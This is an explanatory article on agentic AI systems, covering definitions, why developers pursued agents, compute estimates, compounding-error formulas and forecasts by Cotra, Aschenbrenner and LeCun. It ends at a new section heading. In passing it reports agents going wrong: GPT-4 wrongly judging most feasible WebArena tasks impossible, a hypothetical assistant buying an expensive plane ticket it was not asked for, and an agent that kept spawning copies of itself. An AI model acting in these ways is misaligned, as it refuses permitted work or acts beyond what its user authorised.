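# Agentic AI and computing power: what the goal meant, why it was thought to need more compute, and what the efficiency gains of early 2025 changed

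## What an agentic AI system is, and why developers made it a goal

An agentic AI system, or agent, is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own actions with limited human supervision. Most current agents are built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use the same kind of model, but a chatbot answers one message and waits for the next, while an agent keeps working until it finishes the task or can get no further.

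By 2024 the leading AI developers, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), had made agents their next goal. Many people expected agents to need much more computing power, both to train the models and to run them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model trained at unusually low cost, and people began to dispute whether agents would need that much. The answer depends partly on what an agent does that a chatbot doesn't.

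### One repair, by chatbot and by agent

Suppose a website's login page rejects correct passwords. A programmer using a chatbot pastes the relevant code into the chat and describes the fault. The model replies with an explanation and a corrected version. The programmer copies the correction into the program, runs it, perhaps finds that something else has stopped working, and returns to the chat with the new error message. The model has written some code, but the programmer has found the right file, tested the change and passed all the information between the program and the chat.

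An agent takes over that work. One example is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a version that runs on the user's own computer and changes programs there. *How OpenAI Codex Works*, from the engineering newsletter ByteByteGo, describes what Codex might do when asked to fix a bug in a login module. It might read several files, run the existing tests to see which fail, edit the code, run the tests again, correct a style error and run the tests once more before saving the change.

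The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, does everything else. For the login fault, the two work together as follows:

1. The scaffold assembles the model's input: some standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the programmer's request.
2. The model reads this input and writes a response. The response contains either a tool call, meaning a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its settings (here, "run the tests"), or a final message to the programmer.
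3. If the response contains a tool call, the scaffold checks that the programmer has permitted this kind of action, runs the command and collects the output, such as a list of failed tests.
4. The scaffold adds that output to everything that came before and passes the longer text back to the model, which writes its next response.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final message or the scaffold reaches a limit that the developer has set, such as a maximum number of rounds.

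This cycle is the agent loop. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers from December 2024, stresses the value of real results at each step, because the agent can use them to judge its progress. A chatbot's wrong correction stays wrong until the programmer notices, but when an agent's correction is wrong, the failed test appears in the model's next input and the model can try something else. Each new attempt requires running the model again, which is one reason an agent costs more to run than a chatbot.

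### How developers and researchers define agents

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines "agenticness" as how far a system can reach complex goals in complicated settings while adapting to circumstances and needing little direct supervision. It uses this scale rather than drawing a line between agents and other AI systems. It divides agenticness into four components and gives an example of each.

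The table below lists the components and shows how a recent system compares on each. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

| Component | What it measures | Example from Shavit and colleagues | OpenAI's research intern (2026) |
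|---|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | How hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve | A system that answers questions about law and programming ranks above one that only sorts texts into those two subjects | High: tasks worth several days of skilled work |
| Environmental complexity | How complex the settings are in which the system succeeds, including the number of fields, people and tools involved and the length of time | A program that plays any board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess | Fairly high: long technical tasks, though within one field and one company |
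| Adaptability | How well the system handles new or unexpected circumstances | Human customer-service staff rank above an automated system that follows fixed rules | Uncertain: a well-defined task leaves out many of the surprises that would test it |
| Independent execution | How reliably the system reaches its goal without human intervention | A car that drives itself under certain conditions ranks above a conventional car | Intermediate: the system carries out tasks, and people direct the work |

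The ratings in the last column are inferences from OpenAI's short description, and the company relied on its own measurements when it declared the goal met. The ratings still show why a scale is useful, because a system can rank high on one component and low on another, and simply calling it an agent would hide the difference.

Shavit and colleagues also say that agenticness does not imply consciousness or self-motivation, and they generally assume that humans define the goals. They distinguish it from skill at a given task, although better performance may allow a system to act as an agent where it previously could not. Developers can also raise agenticness through the scaffold. The paper's examples are a tool for running code, which helps with independent execution, and web browsing, which helps with adaptability.

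This last point matters for computing power because it means that training a larger model is only one way to get a better agent. Anthropic's guide gives an example from its work on an agent for SWE-bench, a test made up of real software faults. The engineers spent more time improving the agent's tools than its overall instructions. The model kept making mistakes with file locations after the agent had moved to a different folder. The engineers changed the tool so that it always required the full location, and the mistakes stopped without any change to the model.

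Of the four components, independent execution is probably what most distinguishes a useful product from an impressive demonstration. Shavit and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan when its user asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. One such error can spoil a whole task, and longer tasks have more chances for error. An agent that takes each step correctly 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time (0.99^100), assuming errors are independent and never corrected.

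Anthropic's guide draws a sharper distinction, based on who or what decides the order of the steps. Some of the company's customers used the word "agent" for fully autonomous systems, and others used it for software that follows a fixed procedure. Anthropic groups both under "agentic systems" and then divides them:

- In a workflow, a programmer has written the sequence in advance, and the model fills in each step. One of the guide's examples is a program that has a model outline a document, checks the outline against certain criteria, and then has the model write the document.
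- In an agent, the model directs the process itself and selects tools as it goes.

A workflow could also attempt the login repair. It might find the file, rewrite the faulty function, run the tests and report the result, always in that order. If the tests failed because of a second fault in another file, the workflow would have no step for dealing with it, whereas an agent could open the other file. Anthropic therefore recommends agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps. For everything else it advises developers to use the simplest design that works, and it warns that autonomy brings higher costs and the potential for errors to compound. Agents are also harder to budget for than simple workflows, because a developer knows roughly how many times a simple workflow will run the model for each job, while the number for an agent depends on how the task unfolds.

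By September 2025 Anthropic had settled on a shorter definition. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop" and reports that the field was converging on this view.

Definitions of agentic AI converged only partly. In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto's comparison of existing definitions, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. According to PPC Land's trade-press account, *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources reviewed mentioned objectives and outputs (usually actions), and most definitions also included autonomy. Only 4 sources mentioned the data that a system takes in.

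The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* concludes that "AI agent" and "agentic AI" should not be used interchangeably. An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, while agentic AI generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over a longer period. For OpenAI and Anthropic, however, a single model in a loop can count as an agentic system, and most developers use the two terms for the same thing. The OECD's distinction is still relevant to computing costs, since a system of many agents runs many loops.

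The OECD paper also describes four levels of autonomy in action. At the lowest level, a system only makes recommendations. At the second it acts if a human approves, at the third it acts unless a human steps in, and at the highest it acts with no human involvement. A coding agent can move between these levels when its user changes the permission settings. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) likewise places agents on a sliding scale of autonomy, and argues that the risks outweigh the benefits at the top of the scale.

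### The complaint that "agent" has lost its meaning

So many definitions are in circulation that some researchers have questioned whether the word is still useful. In December 2024 the programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who say "agents" assume everyone else shares their definition. He wrote this in *Building effective agents*, a blog post that praised Anthropic's guide of the same name for its clarity.

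In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) compares two papers from the same AI conference to show how much the meaning of "agent" varies. In one, the agents are language models that work in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they are programs that learn games such as hide and seek by trial and error. Researchers who build tests for "agents" may therefore be testing quite different things, and policymakers may write rules around an obsolete or incomplete definition. Bent also cites a 1995 paper in which Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that "agent" could become a "noise term".

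Bent's remedy has two parts. The first is a minimum standard with three requirements:

- **Environmental impact.** The system takes actions that change its environment in a lasting and measurable way.
- **Goal-directed behavior.** It pursues an objective through several planned steps and adapts to circumstances.
- **State awareness.** It keeps and updates some record of its situation, and that record influences its decisions.

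Simple chatbots fail this standard, as do programs that only sort inputs into categories. Systems that pass move on to the second part, a rating on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behavior, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Each dimension has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, reaches the intermediate level for autonomy and temporal coherence, because it keeps a map and returns to its charger, but only the threshold level for environmental interaction and goal-directed behavior. Bent calls learning and adaptation the vacuum's weakest dimension, because it cannot improve through experience.

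The agent that repairs the login page would qualify, because its edits remain in the files, it works towards passing the tests, and it keeps a record of what it has tried. It meets the third requirement only with the help of the scaffold, which stores the record and supplies it to the language model on each run, since the model retains nothing between runs. The whole system therefore meets the standard, rather than the model alone. Bent accepts that one of two similarly designed systems may qualify while the other does not, because of details in how developers built them.

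Some researchers prefer a loose definition because strict boundaries could exclude valuable work. Bent replies that research needs more precision. A more practical problem is that the five ratings depend on judgment. Bent calls the example ratings illustrative and leaves quantitative tests for each dimension to future research, so for now the framework provides better terms for describing systems but no way to measure them. It also covers robot vacuum cleaners, which need very little computing power. Anthropic's short definition is more useful for estimating computing needs, because each round of the loop runs the model again.

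### Why agents became the goal

The economic case for agents is that they could save more time than chatbots. Someone has to read each of a chatbot's answers and act on it, so the time it saves is limited by how much time its user has to supervise it. Shavit and colleagues expected agents to loosen this limit. In their example, a tool that classifies images might make a radiologist slightly more efficient, but one that also compiled the report and asked the patient basic follow-up questions could save far more time and let the radiologist see many more patients.

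Companies also saw a chance to save on wages. Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) reported that the prospect of using agents "instead of expensive humans" excited some companies and worried many workers. By then, according to Anthropic's guide, several firms that sold AI customer support were already charging clients only for the cases their systems resolved, in effect selling finished work rather than access to software. The guide names customer support and coding as the two most promising uses of agents, in part because success is easy to check in both.

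Shavit and colleagues say these benefits must exceed the cost of setting up the agent and operating it safely. Computing power is part of that cost. If an agent's computing power costs more than the labor it saves is worth, few companies will have a reason to buy it, however capable it is.

OpenAI also needed agents for its founding purpose of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only answers questions could not meet this definition, however good its answers were.

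In July 2024 OpenAI gave agents a specific place on the way to AGI. The news agency Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its employees a scale with five levels. The descriptions below combine two summaries of that report, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) and an article by the trade outlet PYMNTS:

1. **Chatbots** converse in ordinary language.
2. **Reasoners** solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate.
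3. **Agents** take actions, and can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. **Innovators** help with invention.
5. **Organizations** do the work of an entire organization.

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company's systems were at the first level and close to the second. On this scale, agents were two levels away in the summer of 2024, and the level in between was better reasoning. The order is plausible, since a system that cannot solve a problem posed to it directly is unlikely to get through a series of problems by itself.

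Reporters at the time were skeptical of the scale. Axios suggested that OpenAI might be replacing one vague term with another, since "reasoning" could be as hard to specify as AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where on the scale AGI was. The third level is somewhat more concrete than the rest because it includes how long the system acts, measured in days. OpenAI's 2026 claim about its research intern also mentions days, but it refers to how long the same task would take a person, and an agent might finish such a task in far less time.

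OpenAI became more confident in its public statements in January 2025, even though the first agents of 2023 and 2024 had mostly failed at long tasks. In his blog post *Reflections*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI, and that in 2025 the first agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce (Altman, 2025). Soon afterwards, Kevin Weil, the company's chief product officer, said that ChatGPT would go from being very smart to doing things for its users in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

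Both men were describing products that their company intended to sell, and Altman had hedged his forecast with "may". A year later, Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* treated the forecast as a failure. The statements still show clearly what OpenAI was aiming for. Altman also mentioned the cost of that aim in his post, writing that when the company started, it had no idea it would need "such a crazy amount of capital".

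### How to count tokens and computing power

Much of that capital pays for computing power, or compute, and a few basic quantities are enough to estimate how much a model needs.

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a 500-word page is roughly 670 tokens. The context is all the tokens a model reads before producing its next output. It may be only a few hundred tokens in a short chat, but in an agent loop it grows with every round because the scaffold adds the model's responses and the output of its tools. By the time the agent has repaired the login page, the context might include several files of code and three sets of test results.

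Every model has a maximum context length, known as its context window, and Anthropic's 2025 article reports that models recall information less accurately as the window fills up. The article describes three ways to keep an agent going on long tasks:

- **Compaction.** When the context nears its limit, the model summarizes it, and the agent starts again from the summary. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also carries over the five files that it used most recently.
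- **Note-taking.** The agent regularly saves notes outside the context and reads them again later.
- **Sub-agents.** A lead agent hands parts of the task to other agents, each of which starts with an empty context. A sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000.

All three methods keep the context short, but they use compute themselves. The model has to write the summaries and notes, and a sub-agent has to process its own tokens, even those the lead agent never reads.

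The usual unit for compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. Developers also count in chip-hours, meaning one specialized chip running for one hour. Training compute is what it takes to make the model, and the developer uses it once. The largest part has usually gone to pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Inference compute is what it takes to run the finished model, and every request uses more of it.

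Both depend on the number of parameters, the numerical values inside a model that training adjusts. Some models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, the relevant figure is the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token.

The rule of thumb for inference is:

**Inference FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters**

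The factor of 2 is there because each active parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP per token, and a 1,000-token answer (about 750 words) needs about 200 trillion FLOP (2 × 10¹⁴).

The rule of thumb for training is:

**Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

During training, the model first processes each token as it would at inference, which accounts for 2 of the 6 operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic and accounts for the other 4. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (100 billion) × (10 trillion), or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that is roughly 4.2 million chip-hours, or about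 17 days on 10,000 chips.

Both rules are approximations that leave out the work of relating the tokens in the context to one another, which becomes significant when the context is long. The training rule covers a single successful run, so it excludes experiments and failed runs. It also fits pre-training better than reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Generating all the attempts takes extra computation.

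Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and inference takes 2, so total inference compute matches training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For the model in this example, that is 30 trillion tokens. It would reach that total after 30 billion answers if it served only as a chatbot and processed 1,000 tokens per answer, or after 30 million tasks if it served only as an agent and processed 1 million tokens per task.

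## 2023 to 2024: early agents failed, and larger training runs were expected to help

AutoGPT, a free program released in March 2023, was the first agent to attract a large audience. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in an agent loop, so a user could type in a goal and let the model plan the work and call the tools. Later that year, researchers began testing AutoGPT and similar systems on realistic tasks, and the systems failed most of them. The usual explanation was that small errors add up over a long task, so many people concluded that agents needed better models and that better models needed larger training runs.

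### What the first agents could do

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are tedious for a person but not hard. One question is how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial, according to a US government website, and the person who wrote it needed eight minutes to find the answer. The questions come in three levels. Level 1 questions take at most about five steps, Level 2 questions roughly five to ten, and Level 3 questions any number.

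AutoGPT correctly answered 14.4% of the Level 1 questions, one of the 245 at Level 2 and none at Level 3. Its overall score was just under 5%, barely higher than the roughly 4% that GPT-4 scored without tools. AutoGPT was also slow, averaging more than seven minutes on a Level 1 question, compared with about 11 seconds for GPT-4 without tools. GPT-4 did better with plugins, which let it browse the web or run code, but the researchers had to choose suitable plugins for each question by hand.

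Two other tests required agents to operate software. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used working copies of four kinds of website, including an online shop and a discussion forum. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents a whole desktop computer to control by mouse and keyboard, with tasks in spreadsheets, e-mail and other everyday programs.

| Test | Published | Tasks | Best AI score at launch | Human score |
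|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | July 2023 | 812 | 14% | 78% |
| GAIA | November 2023 | 466 | 15% | 92% |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 369 | 12% | 72% |

Some of these failures had little to do with the length of the task. WebArena's instructions at first told the model to stop if a task seemed impossible, and GPT-4 wrongly judged 55% of the feasible tasks to be impossible. Deleting that instruction raised its overall score only from 11.7% to 14.4%. WebArena suggested that agents were bad at exploring and at recovering from failure. In OSWorld, models often clicked in the wrong place on the screen, repeated the same action, or struggled when an unexpected window opened. Length also seemed to matter, since the best OSWorld score fell below 7% on tasks involving several programs.

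Yonadav Shavit, the first author of OpenAI's white paper on agents, described a stranger failure in *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk to the company's public forum (Shavit, 2024). In his example, a user told an agent to optimize its own code. The agent created a second agent with the same instructions, which created a third, and so on, without any of them doing any work.

By January 2025 OpenAI and Google had both built agents that could use a web browser. Fast Company Middle East's *After DeepSeek, the AI giants still have plenty of work* reports disappointing trials of both. The journalist Casey Newton tried Operator, which OpenAI had just released to customers who paid $200 a month. Operator took minutes to write a lesson plan on *The Great Gatsby* that was no better than the one ChatGPT wrote almost instantly, and it was close to useless at ordering groceries. Google had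 demonstrated its experimental agent, Project Mariner, on a grocery order the month before, and the agent was too slow to look like progress. Two reporters' experiences with unfinished products are weak evidence by themselves, but they are consistent with the test results.

Agents have improved a great deal since GAIA's launch. *Long Term Memory* (2024) reports a score of 40.5% on GAIA's test questions, the highest at the time, for a system built on two OpenAI models. A year later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 64.8% on a different set of GAIA questions. The answers to those questions are public, so some models may have seen them in training. Even so, the launch scores are out of date in 2026, and later measurements of long tasks also show large gains.

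### How small errors compound

The effect of small errors on a long task follows a simple rule. If each step succeeds with probability p, and nothing repairs a failed step, then the probability of completing n steps is:

**P(success) = pⁿ**

Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts the success rate on 100 steps from 37% to 90%. The formula can also give the length of task that an agent completes half the time:

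**n = ln 0.5 / ln p**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The answer is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and about 693 when p is 0.999, so making errors ten times rarer makes the feasible task ten times longer. A chatbot user might barely notice a change from 99% to 99.9%, but the same change could extend the tasks an agent can complete from an hour's work to a day's.

Most buyers would want an agent to succeed more than half the time. If they require a 99% success rate for the whole task, they can trust an agent with only one step when p, its chance of completing each step correctly, is 0.99, and with about 10 steps when p is 0.999.

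GAIA's results give a rough check on the formula. GPT-4 with plugins answered 30.3% of Level 1 questions. If Level 2 questions have twice as many steps, the formula predicts a Level 2 score of 0.303², or 9.2%. The actual score was 9.7%. Humans scored 93.9% on Level 1 and 91.8% on Level 2, above the predicted 88%, possibly because people notice their mistakes and go back. The step counts are approximate, though, and Level 2 questions may be harder at each step, so the close match for GPT-4 could be luck.

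The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) makes this assumption in a study of puzzles and treats the result as an upper limit, because one error may make the next step harder. But if nothing repairs errors, further errors don't lower the success rate, because the first one has already ruined the task. The true rate can even be higher than the formula's result when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of the 37% given by the formula.

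The formula also assumes that errors are never fixed, which is even further from how agents work. In the login example, a failed test shows that the correction was wrong, and the model can try again. If an agent catches and fixes nine out of every ten errors, an error rate of 1% has the same effect as one of 0.1%, and the agent can take on tasks ten times as long even though its individual steps are no more accurate.

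Errors that stay in the context can have the opposite effect, because the model reads them again before each new step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this with a simple formula:

**Failure rate at step t ≈ q × (1 + c)^(t−1)**

Here q is the failure rate with no earlier errors, and c is how strongly earlier errors affect that rate. If q is 1% and c is 0.01, the failure rate rises to about 2.7% by step 100. The paper offers the formula only as an intuition and does not estimate c from data, but it would help explain why some agents in OSWorld kept repeating the same useless action.

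A developer can therefore help an agent handle longer tasks by making the model err less often or by making the whole system better at recovering from errors. Larger training runs were the obvious way to reduce errors, but it was much less clear that better recovery needed them.

### Scaling laws

The belief that larger runs would reduce errors rested on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the best-known early version at OpenAI in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. When neither the size of the model nor the amount of text held it back, loss fell steadily as compute rose:

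**Loss ∝ 1 / compute^0.05**

In 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found that developers should increase the number of parameters and the number of training tokens in equal proportion. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so doubling both takes four times the compute.

These laws made large training runs look like a fairly safe investment, because a developer could predict a model's loss before paying to train it. They were a much vaguer guide to how well agents would perform. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts loss by only about 11%. If an agent's errors per step fell no faster than that, making them ten times rarer would take an infeasible 10²⁰ times the compute.

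The argument therefore depends on task errors falling much faster than loss. That is plausible, because much of a model's loss comes from text that nobody could predict, such as the name of a character in a novel, whereas the next step in repairing a program is often far more predictable. A model can also get much better at a skill that makes up a tiny part of its training text while its average loss barely changes.

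WebArena offers modest evidence that larger training runs helped. When Zhou and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the same instructions, GPT-3.5 completed 6.2% of the tasks and GPT-4 completed 14.4%. If the pⁿ formula held and the tasks had equal numbers of steps, GPT-4 would have made about 30% fewer errors per step. But OpenAI changed more than the amount of compute between the two models, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the larger run.

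Researchers at OpenAI made a looser version of the argument. Shavit and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. In his talk the following spring, Shavit said it was reasonable to expect that range to widen as language models improved, but he did not say how much of the improvement would have to come from compute.

### Cotra's effective horizon length

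Scaling laws describe models that learn by predicting text, where feedback comes after every token. An agent may have to take hundreds of actions before it receives feedback on whether it succeeded. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, argued in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that this delay could make training require far more compute. The report estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to make the economy grow about ten times as fast.

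The relevant concept is effective horizon length. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition: it is how much data a model must process, on average, to tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change has made it better or worse. Cotra measures this in subjective seconds, which count the model's experience at roughly human speed. Her formula is:

**Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

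- F is the compute that the model uses per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model. In her example they are 1,700 and 0.8.

The last part of the formula, K × P^α, gives the number of trials the model needs to learn from. Each trial lasts H seconds, so the compute needed for training rises in proportion to H.

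One of her examples is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. A person needs hours of play to get good at a new game, and she sets H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She supposes that the model has at least 3 billion parameters and uses 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. It needs about 65 billion trials, so the training compute is 3,600 × 10¹¹ × (65 billion), or roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $200 million at the price she assumes. If the same model could learn from one-second trials, it would need 3,600 times less compute and cost about $65,000.

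For transformative AI, her median estimates ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending mainly on H. At the top of the range, a single data point lasts several years, according to a summary of the report by Epoch AI, a research institute. Even an ordinary agent that learned only at the end of an eight-hour day whether it had succeeded would need 28,800 times as much training compute as one that got feedback every second, all else being equal.

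Other things may not be equal, though, and Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She gave several reasons why a model might learn a long task without long trials. People can approve or reject individual actions, much as adults praise children for brushing their teeth years before the benefit shows. A developer can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain them together.

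A long task may also require long trials for only a small part of what a model has to learn. Suppose 99.9% of what it has to learn has a horizon of one second, and the remaining 0.1% has a horizon of 10,000 seconds. The average horizon is then about 11 seconds, so training takes about 11 times as much compute as it would with one-second trials, rather than 10,000 times as much. Cotra suggests that something like this happened with OpenAI's system for the video game Dota, which learned to beat people in matches of about 20 minutes with a horizon of only about two minutes. Its skill at fast combat made up for its mediocre long-term strategy.

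She also thought that models trained over short horizons could do plenty of useful work, including customer service, routine coding and a personal assistant's shopping. By her argument, Operator's trouble with groceries did not show that agents needed enormous training runs. She applied the longest horizons to systems that had to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability she thought evolution had shaped over many generations.

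Her forecast underestimated how quickly training would become more efficient. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she came close on spending and chip prices but assumed that better algorithms would add about 30% a year, while a later estimate was about 200%. This doesn't settle the effect of long horizons, but it means that a FLOP requirement calculated with 2020 methods soon becomes too high.

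### Aschenbrenner and "unhobbling"

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had started an AI investment firm, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that was the most widely read forecast of the period. He argued that by 2027 AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. These systems would be agents that a company could hire much like a remote employee.

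He counted progress in factors of ten, starting from GPT-4. His best guess was about five of them by the end of 2027, or 100,000 times as much "effective compute". Two or three would come from more physical computing power. Most of the rest, something like a hundredfold gain, would come from better algorithms, which get the same result with fewer operations.

He also counted "unhobbling", his word for removing limitations that stop a model from using abilities it already has. GPT-4 had no lasting memory of a company's documents or projects, could not use a computer as an employee does, and could work coherently on a problem for only a few hundred tokens. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to fix the last of these, by teaching a model to plan and to correct its own errors. If the model could then work coherently for millions of tokens, it might do work that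 takes a person months.

This part of the forecast explained how a chatbot would become an agent, and it hardly depended on a larger pre-training run. Aschenbrenner's evidence included SWE-bench, the test of real software faults, where GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems by itself and 14% to 23% inside an agent scaffold. In the GAIA results from the year before, GPT-4 similarly answered 9% of Level 1 questions alone and 30% with plugins, although people had picked the plugins.

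AutoGPT is a counterexample, since it also gave GPT-4 tools and a loop but did worse on Level 2 than GPT-4 alone. These additions were evidently not enough when the model could not use them well, and in 2024 nobody knew whether fixing that would take a little extra training or a much stronger model. Unhobbling would also require a lot of inference compute for agents that work for millions of tokens.

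Aschenbrenner expected both kinds of progress to continue together, so he did not need to separate their effects. His essays give little basis for doing so, which makes his forecast weak evidence that agents require vast training runs.

### LeCun's objection: scale does not cure the flaw

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a co-author of GAIA, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from compounding errors. A language model writes each token based on the ones before it. LeCun argued in 2023 that if every token has some chance of making the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. A larger training run may make errors rarer, but the model still works the same way, so he wanted a different design. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports the view, which several researchers shared, that such models are "exponentially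 diverging diffusion processes".

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that this picture doesn't match what models do. They write many pages that hold together, and they often correct themselves partway through. The paper's explanation is that most tokens matter little and a few "key" tokens matter a great deal. If an answer has n tokens, of which k are key, then:

**P(correct) ≈ (1 − error rate on key tokens)^k × (1 − error rate on other tokens)^(n−k)**

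If a model had a 1% chance of error on every token, a 1,000-token answer would almost never be correct (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.004%). If only 50 of those tokens are key, and the model errs on 1% of them and 0.001% of the rest, the answer is correct about 60% of the time. These rates are invented for illustration, but they show how much LeCun's conclusion depends on assuming the same error rate for every token.

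If the reply is right, success falls more slowly, but it still falls exponentially with the number of key decisions unless something corrects the errors. Longer tasks presumably contain more of these decisions. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* gives a reason to doubt that models will always correct themselves. The last digit of a sum or product is easy to find and doesn't depend on the digits before it. Yet the models in this study often got it wrong after writing out the whole answer, and they did better when given the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that a model which has produced a wrong answer may go on making errors.

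LeCun was right that no finite amount of training guarantees success on tasks of unlimited length if errors go uncorrected. But his argument doesn't establish the practical limit. A company that needs 500-step tasks needn't care if its agent would fail after 50,000 steps, and making errors ten times rarer still allows tasks ten times longer. His argument also applies most directly to a model that writes with no outside information. In an agent loop, the model keeps receiving test results and error messages, which it can use to correct its mistakes.

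### Cheap baselines

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, raised a more practical doubt about whether expensive agents were any better than simple ones. They tested three well-known coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. All three agents run the code the model writes and, if it fails, use elaborate methods to improve it, such as having the model reflect on its mistake or explore several alternatives.

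The researchers compared these agents with much simpler strategies. In one, called "warming", the software ran the model again, up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until the code passed the example tests. This was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50% more to run than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. Another simple strategy started with a small, cheap model and moved to larger ones only after a failure. It beat one version of an elaborate agent at less than half the cost.

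Repeated attempts work so well here because the tests show which attempts failed. Suppose a model gets a step right only 60% of the time, but a test catches every failure and the agent can try five times. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵), and the agent needs fewer than two attempts on average. Without any improvement in the model, testing and retrying increase the number of steps the agent can complete in a row half the time from just over one to about 67.

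Few real tasks come with such tests, and repeated attempts also bring diminishing returns. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, whose score rose from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem but needed a million to pass 30%. They also accept that planning and reflection may help on harder problems like those in SWE-bench. HumanEval problems are short, so the study could show little about the long tasks that people most wanted agents to do.

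The finding is mainly a reason to doubt elaborate scaffolds and test results that leave out cost. It is weak evidence against larger training runs, because the simple strategies still relied on GPT-4 or other large models. If a plain loop around a good model does as well as a complicated one, the quality of the model may matter more than the scaffold. The finding also makes early claims about agents harder to interpret, because a developer could raise a score just by paying for more attempts.

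Large differences in cost still appeared a year later. On GAIA, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reported a score of 64.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which cost $666 to run on all 165 questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier and cheaper model, cost $122 in the same scaffold and scored 64.2%, or one fewer correct answer.

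## From late 2024: why running an agent takes more computing power than running a chatbot

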